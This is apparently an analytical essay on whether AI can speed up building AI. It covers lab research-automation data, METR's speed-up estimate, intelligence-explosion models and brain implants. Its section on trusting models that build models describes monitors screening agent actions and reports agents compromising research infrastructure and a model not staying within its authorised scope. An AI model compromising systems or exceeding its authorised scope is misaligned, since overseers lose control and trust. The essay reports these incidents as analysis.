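I think human review is a bottleneck for teams that require it, but it explains only part of the gap between code and releases. A better test would compare companies that dropped human review with similar companies that kept it, and see whether the first group released more software that people used.

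### Whether people still understand the code

Review rates don't measure whether reviewers understood the code they approved. The research that He and colleagues cite on understanding is mixed. Some of it found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code, but in a controlled experiment, developers found code that others had written with AI no harder to change than code written without it. Experience may also matter. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 GitHub developers up to the end of 2024. Beginners used AI most, but only experienced programmers became more productive, possibly because they were better at spotting the AI's mistakes. He and colleagues studied later tools and found that gains were similar at most levels of seniority.

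The agents' code in the Bun port was unusually easy to understand. Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code, because he told the agents to keep the same structure. His team understood the Zig code because they had written it. Carlini's compiler had no earlier version, so anyone who wants to understand it has to start from the agents' code. Carlini used to look for security holes in companies' products for a living, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves.

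Programmers already rely on code they haven't read, since hardly anyone looks at the instructions a compiler produces. But a compiler follows fixed rules and has been tested on millions of programs. An agent may solve the same problem differently each time, so its success on one program is weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next. Programmers who no longer read an agent's code therefore need better tests than they would with a compiler, and writing those tests requires a good understanding of what the program should do.

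## AI laboratories that use AI to build AI

Sumner and Carlini both work for Anthropic, which, like OpenAI, also uses agents to develop its next models. Gains have their best chance of compounding here, because a language model that helps train a better successor gives the company a better tool for training the one after that. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI would design and develop its successor without human help. Neither company claims to have achieved this.

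Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell the models they measure and choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the companies' disclosures as patchy and voluntary, and warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Code, experiments and judgement

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

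Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much faster coding can increase code output. By the same arithmetic as Brooks's bound, an eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had previously taken at least seven eighths of engineers' time. More likely, engineers now write more code for each useful result, for example to try out ideas they would once have dropped.

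Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised a survey in the company's February risk report, partly for its sample size and question framing.

Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times as fast. The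 models can still be compared with one another because they all did the same task.

In another experiment, agents chose their own methods for studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% means doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% means matching the strong model when it is trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of running time, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week, and the computing cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

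Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had chosen badly, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion about 42% of the time.

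Agents were less successful in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). They did all the engineering on two research questions from unpublished conference papers, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail this way, but they fit Anthropic's view that Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals.

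### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 1% of the work in March and 26% in August, and did none at level 5.

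According to the website Globaia, Anthropic built the index by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task and having Claude rate each one using internal records. Staff ratings matched Claude's exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are therefore at least as consistent with staff ratings as those are with one another. But the low agreement among staff also suggests that the line between levels 3 and 4 is vague, and the 26% figure depends on where a rater draws it.

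The 26% also doesn't measure a gain in speed. If people had spent 26% of their time on those tasks and now spent none, the formula 1/(1 − *a*), with *a* = 0.26, implies that work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller because people still supervise the AI, or larger because AI also helps with the other 74%.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which isn't necessarily worth eight hours of a person's work.

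People still had to help with the longer tasks. Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours. This doesn't measure how much time AI saved, because an intervention could be one sentence or an hour of work. But an agent that needs even occasional help can't run unattended overnight, and a researcher can supervise only a limited number of agents at once.

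OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of tasks in AI research and found that the agents still did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but agents may not be the main cause, because available computing power had also grown greatly since 2025. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

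In Brooks's terms, agents are taking over more of the accidental work and some of the essential work, while people still choose what to try. Anthropic argues that this choice may matter less than critics think, because most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

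### Whether the models are improving faster

More code and more experiments help an AI laboratory build AI only if they produce better models sooner. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR published an outside assessment on 5 November, for which Tom Cunningham and three colleagues examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff. The data included unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate of the ratio of the later rate to the earlier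 one as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The researchers judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

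This claim is nearly compatible with Anthropic's August statement, though the two seem to contradict each other. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the same figure. That is below two, but the gain over having no AI at all would be somewhat larger, because AI was already giving some help in the earlier period. METR also had results from newer models.

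The doubling calls for caution because the benchmarks' easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Adding other companies' models reduces the ratio to 1.4. METR thinks this figure could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was merely catching up with competitors, but too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks.

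Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before the report was published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

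Still, METR's estimate is the best evidence in this debate that a design tool is speeding up work on its own successor. It counts against premise 3, that tools don't raise the limit enough, but how strongly depends on whether the gain keeps growing.

Anthropic's speed-up could be a single jump to a higher but steady pace, much as a compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once. If so, 2027 would bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain instead produces the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme pointed out that METR's data fit either possibility. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. The case for continuing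 acceleration therefore relies heavily on a few unreleased models.

### Two equations for progress

Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk expresses the usual argument for an intelligence explosion in two equations. Let *I* be the intelligence of AI systems at time *t*. While people do the designing, their ability is roughly constant, so AI improves at a constant rate *c*:

d*I*/d*t* = *c*, which gives *I* = *ct* + a constant

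Once AI systems do the designing, their ability grows with their intelligence, so the rate is proportional to *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which gives *I* = *Ae*^(*kt*)

*A* is the starting level, and *k* here is a growth rate, not the multiplier in Yudkowsky's analogy. The first equation describes a straight line and the second exponential growth.

Tomasik doubts that the change from humans improving AI to AI improving itself would be so dramatic. Engineers already understand the source code of AI systems and are more intelligent than the systems they improve. It is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something equally intelligent, so progress might slow when AI takes over. AI would also no longer have a more intelligent example to copy, as it now has in humans.

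The constants matter too. Suppose AI starts at level 1 and people working alone would raise it by one level a year, while AI designers working alone would improve it by about 10% a year (*k* = 0.1). The AI built by people would stay ahead for about 36 years. In practice people and AI would work together, so the change would be more gradual than either equation suggests.

More basically, Tomasik questions why the rate should be proportional to *I* at all. The problems may get harder, and the systems may become so complicated that even small improvements take a long time. He thinks the best arguments for an explosion are that digital minds could run much faster than brains and that their owners could copy them. But even greater speed and copying might give only a single jump, and some work can't be divided among many copies.

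### What happens when difficulty rises with the square

Naam tried to show that rising difficulty would prevent a runaway. His claim that a machine could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself used inconsistent assumptions, and correcting them gives levels that rise towards 4. A longer extract in Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, shows that Naam used a better assumption in a second post, where a designer at level 1 can build a mind at level 2. Reaching level *N* then takes *N*² units of work, a designer at level *N* does 4*N* units per period, and the next level is:

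*N*(next) = √(4*N*)

Naam's reader Paul Baumbart put several such rules into a spreadsheet. Growth in intelligence levelled off under nearly all the rules in which difficulty grew faster than intelligence.

The limit depends heavily on how fast difficulty grows. If difficulty is *N* to the power *p*, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2^(*p*/(*p* − 1)).

| Power *p* | Level at which progress stops |
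|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1 | no limit |

Nobody has measured *p* for intelligence or shown that a single number can describe it. After only one or two steps, it would be hard to tell whether *p* was 1.1 or 2, though the two values lead to very different outcomes.

Gwern objects that Naam's calculation keeps computing power fixed, when an AI that has reached level 4 could use more of it. If every generation has ten times as much, the limit under the square rule rises from 4 to 40. If computing power doubles with every generation, the limit disappears and the levels are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An AI that copies itself gets the same effect if the copies can divide the work perfectly, though Brooks's experience with teams suggests that they can't. An AI can also always "design" a machine exactly as intelligent as itself by making a copy, which is a simpler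 reason to reject the 70% figure.

The levelling off also results from a deadline. Naam's rule gives every designer the same amount of time, but a machine at level 4 could work for longer. Reaching level 8 takes 64 units of work, and the machine does 16 per period, so it needs four periods. The next doubling, to level 16, takes eight periods. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence rises at a constant rate, as in Tomasik's equation for human designers.

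The same result follows when each improvement builds on the last. Under the square rule, the work needed for a small further improvement rises in proportion to *I*, as does the designer's ability, so the two cancel out. Other assumptions about the work needed give other kinds of growth.

| Cost of the next small improvement | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | faster than exponential |
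| Stays the same | proportional to *I* | exponential |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | constant | a straight line |
| Rises in proportion to *I*² | proportional to 1/*I* | slower and slower, without a limit |

Compounding therefore overcomes rising difficulty only if the work needed for further improvement grows more slowly than the capacity to do it. We can't tell from METR's two slopes which row applies, because the index has an arbitrary scale, and stretching or compressing it could turn a straight line into a curve.

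Gwern also thinks Naam set the wrong test. A runaway train doesn't have to accelerate forever to escape its driver's control, and AI improvement that ends far above human ability could still change the world. Building general AI requires even less, since machines only have to reach roughly human level. In Naam's example, people have already built a machine twice as capable as their whole team, which should be impossible if the complexity argument is right. Before that point, AI adds to human effort, and rising difficulty slows the work without necessarily stopping it.

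### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues more broadly against the assumption of rapid, sustained growth. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

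One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easiest ones first. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI might help them keep track of what others have discovered, but the easy discoveries would still have already been made.

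Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, using the same arithmetic as Brooks's bound. Improving AI may require new power stations, mines and chip factories, and AI can't build all of these immediately. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. But its view changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in the conclusion. Twelve months is also much too short to test Thorstad's claim.

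Physical limits are a related problem, since transistors consume energy and are approaching the size of atoms. Thorstad adds that performance usually grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains on the usual measures.

This last objection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how people measure performance. On the chess rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Gwern compares a 2016 chess program, rated 3,358, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game, and Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can add up in the same way when a system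 makes many decisions. Thorstad is right, though, that believers in an explosion must define a measure of intelligence and explain why gains on it should bring equal gains in designing AI.

Thorstad examines two attempts to do this. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person was enough to separate inventing a computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that improvement takes less effort as AI gets better, which is the first row of the table above. He supported this with Moore's law, assuming that chips had improved with roughly constant effort, but the research effort behind each doubling had grown enormously.

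Thorstad's strong objections to Bostrom make an endless intelligence explosion look doubtful, but they do much less to support the conclusion that people cannot build general AI. He accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. General AI may be that close to systems that already lead a quarter of the work at one laboratory, or it may depend on a kind of judgement that more of the same work won't produce.

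### Trusting models that build models

Faster research leaves people less time to check each model, so more of the checking falls to AI. In August 2026, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at any one time on its main internal platform. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looks for slower problems in records of completed work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of them reach a person, so people depend on software to choose the right ones.

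Anthropic worries that small faults could compound as models become more capable. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. A model might pass this tendency on to its successor through the data it selects or the training environments it builds, and the fault could become more common and less well understood with each generation. Thompson's altered compiler is a precedent for the simplest form of this inheritance, since it passed its hidden instructions to every compiler it compiled. But an attacker planted those instructions deliberately, and it is not known how large the risk is from accidental faults in language models.

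OpenAI has already had to stop some work because it could not rely on its agents. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down a service it uses for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it further restricted its Astra model because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

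In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allocated to models in the Astra class fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on Astra, but researchers soon used most of the freed computing power for other models.

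In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests revealed the problem before the public could use the model. But a model that does research will also encounter situations nobody thought to test, and some of its mistakes could end up in the next model.

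## Brain implants as a way to raise human capacity

Some people have suggested changing the programmer's brain. If general AI is too complex for programmers to take in, perhaps surgeons could give them implants that improve their memory or link them to their computers faster. This would raise the limit in premise 2 directly, while compilers, libraries and AI agents work around it.

Two kinds of device might help. A memory prosthesis stimulates the brain to help it form or recall memories. A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into it. Doctors have tried both in people, but nearly all the participants had epilepsy, paralysis or another condition that justified the surgery.

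### Vinge's easier road

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. It could come from AI, but also from improving people, which he called intelligence amplification and thought was probably much easier. "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved," he wrote, so engineers would only have to add to a mind that already worked.

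Vinge also saw that his prediction could fail if people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware would then stop improving, and no machine would ever "wake up".

Most of the projects Vinge proposed, such as chess teams made up of a person and a program, kept the computer outside the skull, as Engelbart's had. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help people paralysed by a stroke, and that the brain might learn to use such a slow link even if the electrodes weren't in exactly the right places. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but engineers would first have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and then place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast new path alongside the brain's existing ones would be far harder. Vinge suggested experiments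 on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

So by his own account, the easier approach becomes hard once the link is fast, because a fast link requires the detailed knowledge of the brain that Allen and Greaves expected to come slowly.

In the online discussion of HungryHobo's argument, a programmer doubted that an AI built from neural networks would have a larger working memory than a person. He also thought human-level AI was so far off that people might get brain enhancements first and be more evenly matched with it. As evidence, he cited a memory device that researchers had tested in rats in 2011.

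### How the rat device worked

The device had a tiny chip and 32 electrodes, according to MIT Technology Review's *A First Step Toward a Prosthesis for Memory* (2011). The chip substituted for the connection that carries signals from region CA3 to region CA1 of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that turns incoming information into memories.

The rats had learned a simple task. A rat pressed one of two levers, waited, and then had to press the other one to get a reward. The experiment went like this:

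1. **Record.** Electrodes picked up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of neurons in CA3 and CA1 while the rat did the task.
2. **Model.** A program learned to predict the spikes in CA1 from those in CA3.
3. **Stimulate.** The researchers chemically disrupted the connection between the two regions. The chip then read the spikes in CA3, calculated what CA1 should have done, and delivered matching pulses to CA1.

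For each neuron in CA1, the model calculates a value *w* from moment to moment:

*w* = *u* + *a* + noise

Here *u* is the combined effect of recent spikes in CA3, and *a* is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes. The model predicts a spike whenever *w* reaches a threshold. Most of the difficulty is in *u*, because two spikes together may have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. With 16 inputs and a memory of 50 moments, *u* needs 800 numbers for single spikes and 320,400 for pairs. The researchers therefore looked for simpler versions. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of the field, reports that one version had about a tenth as many free parameters with no loss of accuracy.

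The review *Memory Prosthesis* reports that rats with the disrupted connection chose correctly less than 50% of the time without the device and more than 90% of the time with it. Guessing between two levers gives 50%, so the damaged rats had in effect no memory of which one they had pressed. The device could also improve the performance of rats with a healthy hippocampus, so it interested people who wanted enhancement as well as treatment.

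The program learned the mapping from recordings, so nobody had to know how a rat's brain represents a lever, as Hanson's argument for brain emulation would suggest. But the memory was a single bit, left or right, and Discover's *Brain Implant Restores Memories in Rats by Recording & Playing Them Back* pointed out that human memories are far more detailed. The device also relied on signals it had already recorded, and in people with severe memory loss those signals might be too weak to record.

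### From monkeys to patients

The same researchers next tested the device in monkeys. In one experiment it helped the animals choose the right response, and in another, published in 2013, it strengthened memories as they formed. Discover's *augmenting memory with a neuroprosthesis* raised the question of whether the device worked only because the task was artificial and repetitive, and whether it would help a monkey in the wild. The same doubt applies to nearly all the later trials in people.

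Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported the first test in humans. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers modelled each patient's CA3 and CA1 activity during this task. In later trials, while the patient was looking at the image, they stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted.

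*Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, 2018) describes a pilot study in which stimulation improved patients' short-term memory by 37% over baseline. In a second test, in which patients had to recognise images after a longer delay, the improvement was 35%. A patient who originally got half the answers right would get about 69% right after a 37% improvement.

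Later results suggest that people with the most to recover gain the most. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* compared epilepsy patients with and without a history of head injury. Stimulation helped the injured patients more, as well as those whose memory was already impaired.

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) followed up the 2018 paper by trying to strengthen patients' memories of particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in about 15% and getting worse in about 7%. Nearly all the improvements came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. In this group, memory changed significantly in 37.9% of the combinations, and improvements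 outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

The results were poor for the other patients, who are more relevant to an engineer with a normal memory. Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* quotes Roeder as saying that the team was still learning which methods work best for which people and conditions.

### Stimulating only when memory is failing

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, stimulated the temporal cortex rather than the hippocampus in 25 epilepsy patients. They noted that earlier stimulation of the hippocampus and nearby regions, applied without regard to what the brain was doing, had sometimes helped memory and sometimes disrupted it.

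Patients studied lists of twelve nouns, did arithmetic to stop them rehearsing, and then recalled as many nouns as they could. In at least three sessions without stimulation, a program learned which patterns of brain activity predicted that the patient would forget a word. Given one remembered word and one forgotten word, it could tell which was which about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In later sessions, the system stimulated the brain for half a second whenever the program estimated that the patient had less than a 50% chance of remembering the current word. On other lists, the program made the same estimates but the system delivered no stimulation, so the researchers could compare words from similar moments with and without stimulation.

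Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word (odds ratio 1.18, P = 0.04). Stimulation elsewhere had no significant effect. This relative gain is small in absolute terms. Patients in the group that benefited recalled 26.1% of words in sessions without stimulation, and the system delivered stimulation for about half the words on a list, or about six words. At that recall rate, a 15% gain adds about one word every four lists.

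The timing of stimulation matters for healthy users. Michael Kahana, who led the research programme, said earlier work had shown that stimulation during periods of good function "was likely to make memory worse," the medical journalist Jake Remaly reported. A system that corrects memory lapses might help healthy people somewhat, since they have lapses too, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it could improve anyone's memory beyond its natural best.

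### How fast people can send signals from the brain

Brain-computer interfaces are usually meant to let people who can't move or speak control a computer. Researchers usually measure their speed in bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) counts about one bit per character of English text, because readers can often guess the next letter. A typist who writes 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore produces ten bits a second. The table applies the same rule to the implants the paper cites.

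| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The 2023 speech implant got almost one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary, so its useful rate was lower than the rate in the table. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS, a disease that paralyses muscles, could communicate through an implant at about 32 words a minute with 97.5% of the words correct. This implant was slower but probably much more useful in conversation.

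Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which began implanting its device in people in January 2024, reported that in its own test the first participant selected targets with a cursor at 8 bits a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* describes an independent experiment in which people using an ordinary mouse managed between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show that the implant was faster than a mouse. The same experiment tested Brainfingers, a device that requires no surgery, and it never reached half a bit a second, so surgery does seem to make these devices much faster.

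Neuralink had put its implant in about twenty people by early 2026, by its own count. Its competitor Synchron, whose device reaches the brain through a blood vessel, had implanted it in ten people by 2024. These trials enrolled people with severe paralysis, so the implants should be compared with having no good way to communicate. A healthy programmer can already use a keyboard, which is still much better for entering text.

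### Ten bits a second

Brain implants will presumably become faster than keyboards at some point. Musk has argued that people need this because their fingers are too slow to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister think he has misidentified the bottleneck. They estimate that human behaviour carries about ten bits a second however people express it, and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at that rate even through an implant, so he could use a telephone instead.

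They count the different outcomes a person could have produced, take the logarithm to base 2, and divide by the time. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. One record holder inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded, so he must have taken in all 65 bits in that time, or about 12 a second. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the champion at memorising one took 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Neither person had to move their fingers quickly while taking in the information. Memorising binary digits gives about 5 bits a second, and professional play in the computer game StarCraft gives about 10.

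By comparison, the colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain discards nearly all of this information. Zheng and Meister say nobody knows why the difference is so large, but they suspect it has to do with people thinking about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though considering them all at once would be a huge advantage.

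The estimate of ten bits a second is uncertain. Their own table lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, but only 13 for listening to English. Much of that difference probably comes from how thoroughly each calculation removes the predictable part of language. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, also dispute a constant rate. They asked people to follow a moving target and separated predictable movements from corrections of errors. The information in the corrections rose as the task got harder, which is evidence against a fixed rate. There could still be a ceiling, because people may work below their limit when a task is easy.

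Paradromics, which has an interest in the answer because it develops implants with high data rates, objects that the estimate leaves out most of what happens when people move. Reaching for a cup involves continuous feedback between the senses and the muscles, which the company considers part of conscious experience. This is a good argument for a fast link to a robotic arm but a weak one for programmers, who produce text. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the company's chief executive, Matt Angle, accepts a bottleneck of less than 50 bits a second across many kinds of task. The two estimates therefore differ by about a factor of five, and both are far below the million bits a second that Vinge's optic link would carry.

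Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves open whether thoughts flow much faster than behaviour and an implant could tap them before they slow down, but gives a reason for doubt. An implant may detect words that a person is reading silently, imagining or deliberately holding back. These become communication only when the person selects and confirms them, which still depends on attention and working memory. More electrodes would nonetheless reduce errors and let the system guess more of what the user intends, so Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later.

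Jiang is also sceptical about uploading skills into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on their own hands and on years of correcting mistakes, so copying their brain activity into another person wouldn't transfer the skill. Knowledge of a large program isn't tied to the body in this way, and Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write it into the brain.

### What a designer would need

Typing speed has never limited programmers. The team that wrote the first Fortran compiler produced about six instructions per person per working day, which a good typist could enter in less than a minute. They spent the rest of the day working out what the instructions should be. A faster way to send text to the computer would have saved them almost no time, and would save even less now that AI agents write so much of the code.

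Reading gives a similar result. The review of the Bun port was assumed to proceed at 500 lines an hour, or about 20,000 characters if a line averages 40. People read ordinary prose at around 75,000 characters an hour. The eyes could therefore take in code almost four times as fast as the reviewer can follow it, so a direct link to the brain would deliver the code sooner without helping the reviewer understand it any faster.

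A brain implant could save programmers time looking things up. If a programmer checks a name or a definition 500 times a day and each check takes five seconds, the checks take 42 minutes, or about 9% of an eight-hour day. By the arithmetic of Brooks's bound, eliminating all of that time would make the programmer at most 1.1 times as fast.

Extra storage isn't obviously useful either. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could hold at most about 50 terabytes. A person who took in ten bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than four gigabytes, or about 20 gigabytes at 50 bits a second. People probably forget things for reasons other than a lack of space.

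Designers are limited by their working memory. A faster link to a computer would not necessarily enlarge it, because information from an implant still has to take up one of the few slots in working memory before the person can reason about it. A notebook or a second screen has the same limitation.

Enlarging working memory would help with some designs more than others. If a design can be split into levels of abstraction, someone who could handle five parts at a time instead of four would need nine levels instead of ten to cover a million details, which is a small gain. The benefit would be greater for a design that can't be split up, but such a design might have ten parts that all affect one another, and room for five parts would still not be enough. An implant would have to multiply working memory to make a large difference there, and no trial has come close to that.

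Hampson and colleagues described their first task as a test of short-term or working memory, but they measured how often patients recognised one image, not how many images a patient could remember at once. Patients may have remembered each image more reliably without being able to remember more images at once. None of the trials described above asked participants to design, program or understand a complicated system.

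To measure this directly, researchers could give programmers an unfamiliar program and ask them to plan changes that affect more and more of its parts. The stimulation would be on for some tasks and off for others, in random order. Researchers would compare each programmer's results with and without stimulation, and the programmers wouldn't know which tasks had it. That would avoid the problem METR had with programmers who refused to work without AI. The obstacle is finding healthy programmers willing to have electrodes in their brains.

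### Bostrom's doubts about surgery

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that healthy people would not be willing to get brain implants any time soon. Implanting electrodes can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and the electrodes can move afterwards. Patients with severe disabilities may reasonably accept these risks. A healthy person would need a very large benefit in return, and Bostrom thought enhancement would be much harder than treatment.

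He also thought that most of the benefits were available without surgery. People can already search the internet with a screen and a keyboard. The eye sends the brain millions of bits a second, and a large region of cortex is ready to interpret them. More data would not make people think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too. A computer outside the body is also much easier to upgrade than an implant.

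One reply is that surgery is getting safer. In a US trial of Synchron's device, none of the six participants died or became permanently more disabled because of the device within a year. This is encouraging, but the trial was very small. Even if the true risk were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of no such case among six participants. Neuralink's first participant also had the problem Bostrom described, in which electrodes move. Some of the fine threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, and the company recovered the lost performance by changing its software.

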